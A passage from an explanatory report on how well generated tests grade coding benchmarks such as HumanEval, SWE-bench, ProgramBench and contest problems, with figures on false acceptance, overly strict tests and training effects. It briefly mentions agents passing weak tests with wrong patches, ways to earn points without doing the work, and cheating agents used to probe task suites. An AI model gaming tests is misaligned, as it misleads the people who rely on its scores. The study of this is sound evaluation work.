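The simplest thing to equalise is the information that the person and the model receive. Both could get only the task description, or both could also get the reference solution. The choice affects the result, because a reference solution helps the test writer work out expected outputs, and a patch shows where the old code went wrong. Neither should see the wrong programs that their tests will later grade.

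Giving a model and a developer equal time would make for a very different comparison than giving them equal money. Claude Opus 5 took 37 minutes and $10.56 to write the tests for an average application in *TestSuiteBench*. At $75 an hour, the rate used earlier for reviewing tasks, $10.56 pays for about eight minutes of a developer's work. A developer could hardly write hundreds of tests in 37 minutes, but might write a better suite in a week, at several hundred times the model's cost. A study could report results for several budgets.

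Comparing 50 human-written tests with 50 generated ones would show which are stronger individually. But models can write many more tests for the same money, and a benchmark would use them all, so a study should also compare the full suites. A larger suite has more chances to reject a correct program, and a suite can catch every wrong program by being too strict. The study should therefore run both suites on a varied set of correct programs as well as wrong ones.

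A comparison should use the kind of wrong programs that the tests will be used to grade. For a coding benchmark, these are wrong submissions from several model families, including some that did not write the tests. Researchers would have to collect them before running either suite, so that the sample isn't skewed toward bugs that one suite has already missed. To reliably distinguish a suite that catches 80% of wrong programs from one that catches 85%, a study would need roughly 900 independent wrong programs for each suite, or somewhat fewer if both suites grade the same ones. Many submissions to the same task share a mistake, so the real number would probably be higher.

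## What happens to benchmark results when generated tests are added to human-written ones?

A benchmark can keep its human-written tests and add generated ones to catch wrong programs that the original tests miss. A program then has to pass both sets, so scores can only fall or stay the same. Among the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, scores fell by less than one point on average with one set of added tests and by almost 15 points with another. Some of the larger drop may come from added tests that are too strict. Agents with similar scores changed places in the rankings, while models with very different scores mostly kept their order.

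In the score formula, added tests can lower the false acceptance rate, a, but can also raise the false rejection rate, r. They separate good models from bad ones better only if a falls by more than r rises. Suppose the original tests pass 30% of wrong programs and fail 5% of correct ones, so the factor 1 − r − a is 0.65. If adding tests changes these rates to 15% and 10%, the factor rises to 0.75. If r rises to 25% instead, the factor drops to 0.60, and the benchmark is stricter but less informative. Correct programs that the original tests reject will still fail unless someone loosens those tests, as Aggarwal and Hu did.

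### EvalPlus: new inputs, trusted answers

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach with a tool called EvalPlus and applied it to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises with about ten tests each. ChatGPT read each reference solution and suggested about 30 new inputs. A program then made small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list, to produce hundreds more. The reference solution supplied the expected outputs, so ChatGPT did not have to predict them.

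GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% when generated tests raised the average to 764 tests per exercise. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the expanded set.

This method depends on correct reference solutions, and Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's. One was in `valid_date`, where missing brackets made the function reject 31 December. A test using that date, with its expected answer taken from the function, would have failed every correct program. The researchers therefore rewrote all the reference solutions. They also wrote rules defining valid inputs for 83 exercises, so that no test would depend on how a program handles input the task doesn't cover.

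About 16 tests could replace the full set of 764 with little loss. The most useful way to choose tests was to pick those that caught wrong programs from other models. About 14 tests chosen this way gave GPT-4 a score of 78.7%, close to the 76.2% from the full set. About 11 tests chosen for branch coverage gave it 86.0%, and 11 chosen for killing mutants gave it 82.9%.

### UTBoost: extra tests for SWE-bench

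For a HumanEval exercise, a new test needs little more than a new input. In a large project, the test writer also has to find the right place for the test and set up whatever it depends on. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose up to three files, then a function or class, then particular lines. It wrote tests from the issue, the code around those lines and the developers' tests. The researchers ran these tests on the gold patch and on agents' patches that had passed the benchmark. When an agent's patch behaved differently from the gold patch, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had missed something.

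In one task from seaborn, a library for drawing charts, a function that fits a curve to data had to handle missing values. The developers' test used data with values missing from both x and y. An agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if different numbers of values were left. The patch passed the developers' test but failed a new one in which only x had a missing value.

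The new tests exposed gaps in the existing tests for 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and 26 of the 500 in Verified. Of the patches that had passed the existing tests for those tasks, 170 of 599 in Lite and 92 of 584 in Verified failed the new tests.

The researchers also repaired the script that reads SWE-bench's test logs. When Django printed a test's name and description on separate lines, the script could record the description as the name, as it did with "Regression for #9362". The repaired script exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified.

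Together, the new tests and the repaired script found 176 wrongly accepted patches in Lite and 169 in Verified. If these totals count each patch once, the new tests caught 170 of the patches in Lite and 92 in Verified. The repaired script would then have caught the other 77 in Verified, nearly half the total, using only the old tests' results.

These corrections changed the rank of 18 of 44 agents on Lite (40.9%) and 11 of 45 on Verified (24.4%). Most moves were small, and no agent on Lite moved more than three places. At the top of Verified, Amazon Q Developer Agent lost seven tasks and devlo lost three, which turned Amazon's 0.8-point lead into a tie at 53.6%.

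### How SWE-ABS builds stricter tests

Boxi Yu, the first author of *UTBoost*, also led the work on *SWE-ABS*, which uses a more aggressive method:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the developers' tests, then writes more tests, including unusual cases.
2. It looks for details in its tests that come from the gold patch rather than the issue, such as an exact error message or a particular order, and loosens them. The researchers check that the gold patch still passes.
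3. A program finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. GPT-5 writes tests for any of these lines that the tests don't yet run.
4. GPT-5 writes up to two mutants per task, which are plausible wrong patches that pass the developers' tests. Three model votes decide whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the gold patch.
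5. If a wrong mutant still passes, GPT-5 writes a test that rejects it and accepts the gold patch. If a mutant that behaves like the gold patch fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

The second step sometimes leaves a test too strict. In a task from astropy, an astronomy library, GPT-5 first wrote a test that required the full text of an error message, then changed it to look for a few parts of the message, including "expected", "found" and "first column". A correct patch that worded the error differently could still fail.

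The Django password task from the first section, django-10973, shows what the last two steps add. The correct and wrong patches differ in one line:

```
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)   # gold patch
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd        # wrong patches
```

| Password in the test | Value from the gold patch | Value from the wrong patches | Do the wrong patches pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the text "secret" | the text "secret" | the text "secret" | yes |
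| the number 123456 | the text "123456" | the number 123456 | no |

The developers' test used the password "secret", which runs either line completely, so the third step would find nothing missing. A mutant without `str` would also pass that test, so GPT-5 would have to find a password that exposes the difference, such as the number.

GPT-5's mutants can be just as subtle. Another astropy task involved a file format that accepts the word "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. One mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but rejected "No", and it still passed the existing tests.

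The model's descriptions of its mutants were sometimes wrong. In a task from Matplotlib, the description listed a change in how gridlines behave, but the model had only left out a comment. The votes are meant to catch such errors, and in a sample of 100 mutants they matched human judgements 98% of the time.

### Lower scores and a partly reshuffled ranking

The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 previously accepted patches from the top 30 agents. At least one of these patches failed on 251 of the 500 tasks, and Yu, Cao and colleagues call those 251 tasks "strengthened". The leading agent's score fell 16.6 points, from 78.8% to 62.2%, compared with an average loss of 14.56 points. With the tests from *UTBoost*, the same agents lost an average of only 0.70 points.

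To see which steps mattered, the researchers measured the effect of adding them in turn:

| Tests used | Strengthened tasks | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| First generated tests | 190 | 10.34 points |
| With tests for lines not yet run | 198 | 11.30 points |
| With tests based on mutants | 251 | 14.56 points |

Most of the fall came from asking GPT-5 for more tests and showing it the gold patch. Tests for missed lines added about one point to the fall, and the mutants added about three. The newer model and the information it received therefore probably explain much of the large difference from *UTBoost*. *UTBoost* also had people review each disagreement before counting a task as poorly tested, whereas *SWE-ABS* had people look for overly strict tests afterwards.

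How far scores fall also depends on which model writes the tests. GPT-5 and the open model GLM-4.7 each strengthened 31 of 50 tasks. The average score fell by 19.4 points with GPT-5's tests and 15.9 with GLM-4.7's.

All 30 agents changed rank under the stricter tests. Bloop rose from 25th to 14th, and an older version of TRAE fell from 7th to 18th. The order stayed broadly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between the old and new rankings. Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests had a similar effect on a later leaderboard, with a correlation of about 0.87.

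Many of these agents had similar scores, so even the tests from *UTBoost* changed the rank of 24 of them, although the correlation stayed at 0.98.

Rankings changed much less when the models' scores covered a wider range. Yu, Cao and colleagues also regraded 29 models that all used the same simple agent and had original scores from 8% to 74.4%. Seventeen models kept their rank, and none moved more than three places. The rank correlation, calculated from the published ranks, is about 0.99. The tests rejected 21% to 34% of each model's accepted patches, and the differences between models were usually too small to move one past another.

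Harder tasks don't necessarily have stronger tests, and weak tests are clearly not limited to the older benchmark, Verified. The new tests strengthened the test suites for 97 of the 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks studied, all of which at least one agent had solved, and scores fell by 16.46 points on average. This isn't directly comparable with the result for Verified, because that set also included tasks that no agent had solved, which had no accepted patches for the new tests to reject.

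The model calls for all 500 Verified tasks cost about $1,250, or $4.98 per strengthened task. *UTBoost*'s cost per strengthened task was $80, mostly because it strengthened only 10 tasks on this leaderboard. Neither per-task figure includes the time people spent checking the tests.

### When the new tests are too strict

Generated tests can also be overspecified, and correct fixes often differ from the gold patch. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches differed from the developers' code, some because they changed a different part of the program.

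After generating the tests for *SWE-ABS*, the researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with tests that required details of the gold patch. One of these tasks came from pytest, a testing tool that crashed when it tried to display binary data. The gold patch prevented the crash and also shortened the displayed text to 42 characters. A generated test required this limit, although the issue didn't mention it. The researchers corrected the tests for all 53 tasks before calculating the main results.

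They describe 10.6% as a false-negative rate, but it is the share of tasks with faulty tests (53 of 500), not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected. The pytest test, for example, might have rejected every agent's patch or none of them. The average task had 22 accepted patches, so at that average the faulty tests could have rejected anywhere from 0 to about 1,170 correct patches. Wu and colleagues keep rates calculated over tasks separate from rates calculated over patches for this kind of reason.

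The 10.6% also applies to the tests before people corrected them. Nobody has measured how many correct patches the final tests reject. The number would be zero if the inspection had found every fault and the corrections were perfect.

A useful check is to ignore the new tests for those 53 tasks altogether:

| Result | With the corrected tests | Without new tests for the 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted patches rejected | 2,184 | 1,683 |
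| Average drop | 14.56 points | 11.22 points |
| Strengthened tasks | 251 | 206 |
| Rank correlation | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Most of the drop remains, so the faults that people found can't explain it. The average drop of 11.22 points still covers all 500 tasks, with the original results used for those 53. Over the other 447 tasks alone, the drop is about 12.6 points.

The remaining 501 rejected patches all come from the 53 corrected tasks, about 9.5 per task compared with 3.8 on the other tasks. The original tests for these tasks may have been unusually weak, or some corrected tests may still be too strict. If some are still too strict, the smaller fall is closer to the truth.

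Two of the authors also classified 100 patches that had passed the original tests but failed the new ones. They found 47 logic errors and 35 incomplete fixes. In one Django task, a button that saves a copy of a record should appear for anyone allowed to add records, but the agent's patch showed it only to people who could both add and change them. That patch was clearly wrong. The password case, which they classified as a type mismatch, is more debatable because the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords. They had no category for correct patches that the new tests wrongly rejected, so the sample gives a good idea of the errors in the patches but not of how many rejections were wrong.

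Checking the tests may cost much more than generating them. If people needed 27 minutes per task, as estimated earlier for SWE-bench Verified, checking all 500 tasks would take 225 hours. At $75 an hour, that would cost about $17,000, more than 13 times the cost of the model calls.

### Turning counterexamples into tests

Tests can also affect what a model learns. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and coding agents are often rewarded for passing tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains that false acceptances then reinforce wrong behaviour and false rejections penalise correct behaviour. More attempts don't average these errors out because, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out, the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time.

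In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for both errors in SWE-Gym, whose training tasks use tests from real projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol first judged every assertion in the FAIL_TO_PASS tests of 2,001 tasks. If either model suspected that an assertion was too strict, agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue and ran the tests on them. In 1,091 tasks (55%), a fix that at least one model considered reasonable failed the tests.

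The researchers removed most of these tasks and repaired 184, nearly always by adding the missing requirement to the description. One task in moto, a tool that imitates Amazon's cloud services, was to produce an error when somebody removes a permission that doesn't exist. The test also required an exact error message, which the description didn't give. Once the researchers added that message to the description, a small model solved the task in seven of eight attempts, up from none.

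To find wrong patches that had passed the tests, the researchers collected 1,854 passing patches by the small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on a set of audited tasks. Claude and GPT judged each patch without seeing the gold patch or the tests. A model that thought a patch was wrong wrote a counterexample, a script meant to expose the mistake. A patch counted as wrong only if both models judged it incorrect and a script produced the same output on the original code and the gold patch but a different output on the patch being judged.

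By this rule, 484 patches (26%) were wrong, and another 37% remained undecided. The true number of wrong patches is probably higher, because the rule finds only patches that break something that worked before and could miss an incomplete fix.

Each successful counterexample became a candidate for a new regression test. The researchers kept it only if:

- the original code and the gold patch passed it
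- the wrong patch failed it
- every other accepted patch that they had not found to be wrong passed it.

The third condition helps exclude overspecified tests because it requires a test to accept solutions other than the gold patch. A later check removed tests that rejected patches from training runs, unless both models judged those patches incorrect. The remaining 493 tests, covering 143 tasks, rejected 264 of the 484 wrong patches.

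This caution leaves some wrong patches undetected. In a task from pydantic, a library for checking data, the counterexamples produced five tests. The researchers dropped four of them because they also rejected patches that the models disagreed about. The remaining test caught only one of the five wrong patches. Another 81 tasks with wrong patches got no new tests, usually because they had no other accepted patch to check a test against.

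Two of the authors checked 105 randomly selected items without AI help and without knowing the models' verdicts:

| Items | Models' verdict | People's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 45 assertions | too strict | both agreed that the task left the detail open in 33 |
| 30 assertions | acceptable | one person found 3 that the task left open, the other found 1 |
| 15 patches | wrong | one person judged 10 wrong, the other 12 |
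| 15 patches | correct | each person judged 1 wrong |

The models and people agreed fairly well, but each person declined to call at least three of the 15 "wrong" patches wrong, even though a script had shown a difference in behaviour. The sample was small and covered the verdicts rather than the 493 new tests. An AI reviewer, not a person, checked 30 of the rejections those tests produced and agreed with all of them.

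### What cleaner tests did to trained agents

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on different sets of 512 tasks. The model made eight attempts at a task, and training favoured those with a higher reward than the others. If all eight passed or all eight failed, it learned nothing from that group. The researchers trained three models on each set and tested them on tasks from projects that weren't in the training data. The table gives average success rates:

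| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, with never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with the new tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than models trained on a set of original tasks matched in size and difficulty. Scores from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but when gains were averaged over both, every run on the audited tasks improved more than every run on the original ones. Only 42 of the audited tasks had a repaired description, so most of the benefit probably came from replacing tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes.

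A common shortcut is to drop tasks that a model never solves. This removes many faulty tasks, since 74% of the never-solved tasks in the original set had tests that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks the model sometimes solved. But the never-solved tasks had little influence on training, because all eight attempts usually got a reward of zero. The shortcut left in place the faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved, which supplied about a fifth of the groups of attempts it could learn from.

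One of those tasks asked for a warning when someone used an outdated feature of pandas. The issue didn't give the wording, but the test required the developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning. The two that reproduced the developers' sentence earned the reward, while four others failed only because they used different words, so training favoured the original wording over equally good fixes.

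The new tests aimed at wrong patches had no such clear benefit. Training reward was about 13 points lower on the tasks that had them, and reward fell by about as much when the researchers applied the same tests to patches from models trained without them. The tests exposed more mistakes, but the model trained with them barely learned to avoid those mistakes. In the two runs the researchers compared, it passed the new tests only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than expected.

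Stronger tests may still be useful for training. The new tests covered only 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the wrong patches in a later sample. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) found higher scores on unseen tasks after strengthening tests, although the training reward also fell. According to Zhang and colleagues, that study used 4,889 tasks whose tests were too loose, but only one training run per comparison.

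The evaluation of the trained models could also have missed an improvement, because it used the benchmarks' original tests, which accept many wrong patches. If a model learned to write a correct patch where it had previously written a wrong one that passed, its score would stay the same. Regrading the trained models' patches with the stricter tests from *SWE-ABS* could reveal such a change.

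## Can a benchmark rely on generated tests alone?

A benchmark can come close to relying on generated tests alone if a trusted program already does what the task asks. A language model then only has to choose inputs, and the trusted program supplies the expected outputs. ProgramBench, which Yang and colleagues released in May 2026, builds most of its tests this way. Programming contests offer a better check on the method, because official judges have already given verdicts on huge numbers of programs. In one check, about a fifth of the human-written programs that passed the generated tests were wrong.

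### Letting a program supply the answers

ProgramBench gives a model a compiled program that it can run but not read, along with the program's documentation. The model has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecFirst*, express the grading as a formula. Let B(a, s) be what the original program returns for the command-line arguments a and the input text s. A test consists of a, s and the recorded B(a, s). A new program N then scores:

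**score = share of tests in which N(a, s) = B(a, s)**

As with EvalPlus, the model never has to predict an output. For the shipping function from an earlier section, it would choose an order of 100 and record the 0 that a correct version returns.

Other errors remain. If the model writing the tests never chooses 100 as an input, a program with the `>` bug passes. If the trusted program has that bug itself, the recorded answer for 100 is 5 and every correct program fails. The trusted program also determines details that may not be specified in the task, such as whether the charge is printed as 5, 5.0 or 5.00. A test that records one of these formats can reject the other two. ProgramBench tries to avoid this problem by letting the model being graded run the original program and see the format.

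### How ProgramBench builds its test suites

Yang and colleagues built the 200 tasks in these steps:

1. They chose open-source projects that compile into a standalone program, mostly in Rust, Go, C or C++. The projects range from small terminal tools to FFmpeg, which converts audio and video.
2. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 compiled each project to produce the reference program.
3. An agent read the source code, documentation and existing tests, ran the program, and wrote tests in Python. It kept measuring line coverage and wrote more tests for lines that none had run. It also copied suitable tests from the project.
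4. A linter, which is a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code, flagged weak assertions for the agent to rewrite. It flags tests that check only whether the program exited normally, look for a very short piece of text, or accept either of two results.
5. The researchers removed every test that the reference program failed or passed only sometimes, and every test that a dummy program passed.
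6. An agent cleared away the source code and tests, leaving the program and its documentation for the model.

Each task cost at most $9 in model calls, because an agent could spend up to $3 on each of its three jobs. OpenAI's human reviews for SWE-bench Verified cost about $340 per finished task, by the earlier estimate.

The suites contain 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task, ranging from 224 to 14,645. Coverage guidance accounts for much of their size. When Yang and colleagues simply asked an agent for a comprehensive suite, it wrote about 28 tests per task. When they made six separate requests, each on a topic such as configuration or help text, it wrote about 52.

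These suites are not purely generated, however. The agent took 20.5% of the tests from the projects' own suites, including those of SQLite and PHP. Yang and colleagues compared the average line coverage of the resulting suites with that of the developers' tests:

| Projects compared | ProgramBench suites | Developers' suites |
|---|---|---|
| 100 projects, with any kind of developers' tests | 79.7% | 56.8% |
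| 12 projects whose developers test the whole program | 64.5% | 66.1% |

The second row compares more similar kinds of test. Its 64.5% is the average of the 12 published results, although the paper's text gives 62.2%. ProgramBench's suites had higher coverage on six of the 12 projects, but on four they had coverage more than 10 points lower. The largest gap was for Typst, a typesetting program, at 66% against 85%. For Doxygen, which produces documentation from source code, the generated tests ran 13% of the lines. A new program could leave out much of what the other 87% do and still pass.

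### How strong are the assertions?

Coverage doesn't measure assertions, so Yang and colleagues also ran the tests on the dummy program. It passed 18.5% of the tests written without the linter and 3.7% of those written with it. The researchers then removed the tests it still passed. Four leading models' pass rates were 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the stricter tests, but their ranking stayed the same.

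A dummy program is much easier to catch than a real submission, which may fail in only a few cases. The paper does not report running the suites on programs with realistic, known faults, so it gives no false acceptance rate.

Two of the paper's example tests have weaknesses. One, for the database DuckDB, loads a table in which Alice has the value 100 and Bob has 200. It queries the names of people with a value above 150, then checks that the output contains "Bob" and not "Alice". A program that printed Bob's whole record instead of only his name would pass. The linter is meant to flag any search for text shorter than 15 characters, which includes the search for "Bob".

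The other example, a test for the compression tool zstd, can reject a correct program. It compresses 4,096 random bytes, sets one byte in the middle of the compressed file to 255, and passes only if zstd reports that the file is damaged. Random data hardly compresses, so that byte is also random and is already 255 in about one of every 256 runs. In those runs the file is undamaged, and the test fails because zstd correctly reports no problem. A few trial runs on the reference program would probably not reveal this flaw.

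### Behaviour that nobody described

Yang and colleagues treat the reference program as the complete specification. They consider any behaviour that repeats reliably fair to test, because the model could have seen it by running the same command. They argue that deciding by hand which details matter would be too subjective. They checked all 200 tasks for tests that used an option or subcommand missing from the documentation and found none. They also identified five tasks where details such as rounding might affect the output, but found no tests that depended on those details.

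Users have since found exceptions. The post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* reports that the tests for seqtk, a tool for biological sequences, use two subcommands that the documentation doesn't mention, one of them called `kfreq`. A model can run seqtk, but that helps little because the model has no reason to type `kfreq`. The post compares this to a backdoor that changes a program's behavior only when someone enters a secret string.

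Most undocumented behaviour is easier to find. Chen and colleagues describe a task based on gomplate, which fills in text templates and has far more functions than its introductory documentation covers. GPT-5.5 got a full list of the function groups on its fourth turn, but its finished program left out six of them, and 126 tests failed. Those failures seem fair, because the model had the information it needed.

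Chen and colleagues also had one agent explore each program and write a specification before another started coding. This raised test pass rates by 6.9% to 21.3%, depending on the model. Many of the failed tests therefore involved behaviour that more thorough exploration could uncover.

When Egashira and colleagues reused ProgramBench's suites for *TestSuiteBench*, they removed tests that needed internet access or excessive computing resources, or that gave inconsistent results. They kept 165 of the 200 tasks, and the suites for those tasks shrank by an average of 5.7%.

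In 20 of the remaining tasks, the specification derived from the tests required an error message that gave an exact place in the original source code, such as "panicked at src/main.rs:24:40". A panic is a crash in a Rust program, and the numbers are the line and column where it happened. The output therefore includes a detail of the source code, although Yang and colleagues had argued that tests of a program's output can't depend on that code. Such a test also treats a crash as correct behaviour, so a new program that handled the input properly would fail. Egashira and colleagues removed these tests, but warn that less obvious faults copied from the original programs may remain.

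One of the main benefits of a reference program is that benchmark builders can remove the tests it fails, which could otherwise reject correct submissions. A commenter on *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* noticed that one task's suite marked 79 tests, about a tenth of the total, as ignored for this reason. The commenter took this as a sign that the tests were bad, but this complaint is less convincing than the previous one because those tests had already been excluded.

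Epoch AI's similar benchmark, MirrorCode, requires a new program's output to match the original's exactly. This rules out weak assertions like the one about Bob, but it also means a program fails if any incidental detail of its output differs. According to Yang and colleagues, MirrorCode's makers dealt with this by hand-picking programs that a human engineer could feasibly rebuild.

### An animation that the tests hardly check

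The program cmatrix fills a terminal with falling characters. *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (2026), a blog post by a user who reran three of the benchmark's tasks, points out that most of the cmatrix tests check command-line options. The few that concern the animation check only that something happened. A program with a poor animation could therefore get a very high score.

DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, passed 99% of the cmatrix tests in three of the user's four runs and 81% in the other. The code for one of its programs contained the names of cmatrix's original authors, so memorisation may also have helped.

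No model fully solved any task in the original paper, but GPT-5.5 solved cmatrix about a week after the release, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), an interview with John Yang. Passing these tests is weak evidence that its animation was excellent, though it may have been.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a set of 50 new tasks that aims to fix faults in the original ProgramBench: duplicate tests, poor software environments, ways to earn points without doing the work, and unfair requirements. Duplicate tests matter mainly when a benchmark gives partial credit instead of requiring a program to pass every test. For example, if ten tests check the help text and one checks the main calculation, a program that only prints help gets partial credit of 10 out of 11.

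Vetto uses up to 15 separate test-writing runs per task, spread over five models, then removes redundant tests. Other agents look for faults, repair them, and try to cheat. People decide unclear cases and give final approval.

Vetto has an interest in finding fault with the original, since it promotes its own method of producing such tasks and recommends them for training models. But the exact crash locations that Egashira and colleagues found support its complaint about unfair requirements. The benefit of using five models is less certain, since combining three models' test suites helped only a little on *TestSuiteBench*.

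### Checking generated tests against known verdicts

A contest site keeps its official tests private in most cases, but it will judge any program that somebody submits. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, used such verdicts to evaluate HardTests, their collection of generated tests for 26,600 contest problems. GPT-4o produced the inputs in several ways:

- It wrote ten small inputs directly.
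- It wrote a program that generates random inputs within the problem's limits, which the researchers ran 20 times.
- If the answers fell into categories such as Yes and No, it instead wrote a generator for each category, so that the tests would not all have the same answer.
- It described flawed solutions, worked out where they would fail, and wrote generators for those cases.

The flawed solutions help because random inputs often miss programs that are too slow. One problem gives a tree, a branching structure of connected points, and asks for the total distance from every point to the root. A simple program follows the path from each point to the root separately. In a typical random tree with 100,000 points, the paths average about 12 steps, so the program needs about 1.2 million steps. If the tree is a single chain, the program needs about 5 billion steps and exceeds the contest's time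 limit.

GPT-4o also wrote a validator for each problem, a program that discards inputs breaking the problem's rules. To get the expected outputs, the researchers ran up to eight human-written solutions. If two of them agreed on more than 90% of the inputs, those inputs and the agreed outputs became the tests. Requiring agreement guards against a fault in any single solution.

A model's mistake can still affect the verdict. In 25.4% of the problems, more than one output can be correct, for example when a list may be in any order, and GPT-4o wrote the function that compares outputs for those problems. The model calls cost an average of $0.23 per problem.

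He and colleagues report two measures:

**precision = correct programs that pass ÷ all programs that pass**

**recall = correct programs that pass ÷ all correct programs**

Recall is 1 − r in the score formula. Precision depends on the share of programs that are correct as well as on a, so it isn't simply 1 − a. Suppose a suite rejects 5% of correct programs and accepts 10% of wrong ones. Its precision is 90% if half of the programs are correct, but 51% if only a tenth are. Precision figures are therefore comparable only between suites that grade the same programs.

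The researchers graded programs from three models on 1,253 problems, and ten human submissions for each of 800 problems. They compared HardTests with two older collections of generated tests, TACO and CodeContests. The table gives precision, then recall, for two of the models and the human submissions:

| Programs | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0%, 79.0% | 51.6%, 86.0% | 79.2%, 91.7% |
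| GPT-4o | 87.8%, 75.4% | 84.7%, 89.0% | 93.2%, 96.5% |
| Human submissions | 81.5%, 80.8% | 77.9%, 86.3% | 79.1%, 93.0% |

Averaged over both older collections and all four sources of programs, HardTests had 11.2 points higher precision and 11.0 points higher recall. Official tests and judges supplied the true verdicts, so the table also shows how far generated tests fall short of the official ones. On human submissions, HardTests rejected 7% of the correct programs, and 21% of the programs it accepted were wrong. TACO had slightly higher precision on these submissions but rejected 19% of the correct programs.

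HardTests has a larger advantage on model-written programs, which He and colleagues attribute to its ability to catch slow code. Among the wrong programs, 30.0% of those written by models failed because they were too slow, compared with 14.9% of those written by humans. The three models that wrote the programs date from 2024, so current models may make different mistakes.

The choice of inputs greatly affected precision, even with trusted outputs. On the Qwen programs, precision was 42% with just the inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly. It rose to 65% after adding the random and category generators, and to 79% after also adding the inputs aimed at flawed solutions. Recall fell by less than one percentage point in total.

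Yang and colleagues separately found in TestCase-Eval that model-written inputs exposed slow programs less often than incorrect ones. Inputs from GPT-4.1 exposed 42.0% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 20.9% of those that were too slow.

Invalid inputs can cause correct programs to fail. In *CodeContests+* (2025), an AI agent system built validators that checked the 1.18 million generated tests in the original CodeContests. Only 67.1% passed, though the validators may have wrongly rejected some tests. A trusted solution usually returns something even for an invalid input, and a correct submission may fail the test because it returns something else or crashes. This probably explains part of the original collection's lower recall. *CodeContests+* replaces the old tests with 25 to 98 new ones per problem, all of which passed the validators.

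### What the design needs from a task

A benchmark can rely on generated tests with more confidence when:

- a finished program gives the right answer wherever the tests use it, ideally with independently written programs that agree
- the model can learn every tested behaviour from the description or by running the program
- the inputs are valid and include cases that expose plausible mistakes
- the comparison accepts every correct output
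- programs with known verdicts are available for measuring both error rates.

Contest problems can meet all of these conditions. ProgramBench has the finished programs and lets models run them, but it has no collection of rewritten programs with known verdicts.

Changes to an existing project rarely meet even the first two conditions. The only finished program is usually the project with the developers' fix, which reflects one choice among several. In django-16667, a model could run the fixed code on an enormous year and correctly record the output "0-0-0", but a test that expects that output would still reject the other reasonable fix.

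Letting models run the fixed version, as ProgramBench does, would remove the guesswork. But SWE-bench's projects are in Python, which normally runs from readable source code, so models could copy the fix. Egashira and colleagues give the same reason for ProgramBench's restriction to compiled languages. A benchmark could keep the fixed version on another machine and return only its outputs, but models would then be imitating those outputs instead of working out what a bug report requires.

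Independent solutions are also scarce. HardTests could use up to eight human-written programs per problem, while an issue in a real project normally has one merged fix. Agents can write more fixes, but they may all misunderstand the issue in the same way.

The old version of a project can still serve as the trusted program for behaviour that a change should not alter. Zhang and colleagues used it this way when they required new regression tests to pass on both the original code and the gold patch. The old version can't supply the expected result for the bug being fixed, because its behaviour there is wrong.

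## Do test-based scores agree with the judgement of reviewers?

Models score much higher when tests grade their patches than they would if the project's maintainers did. In a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, the average gap was 24 percentage points. Part of the gap comes from style and project conventions, which tests don't try to measure. Models are cheaper reviewers than maintainers, but they often accept wrong code or reject correct code. Some graders that read a patch without running it pick good patches more often than generated tests do, but the studies that found this used project tests to decide which patches were good.

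### What tests leave out

A test suite can only check what a program does while the tests run. Tests can measure a program's speed, for example, but agents seldom write such tests. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), agents changed tests in more than a third of their fixes for performance problems, but only one fix in nine included a performance test.

Tests are even less informative about refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing its behaviour. Raghavendra and colleagues included 70 refactoring tasks in *SWE Atlas*. On tests alone, every model would have passed 60–80% of the tasks. When a language model checked the same work against criteria written by experts, pass rates were about 15 to 40 points lower. One criterion was whether the agent had removed old definitions and unused imports. A program with two copies of the same function can pass every test, but it is harder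 to maintain.

### Maintainers review patches that passed

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Two of them maintain scikit-learn, one Sphinx and one pytest. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's counts for each model add up to 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and the other 31 had failed.

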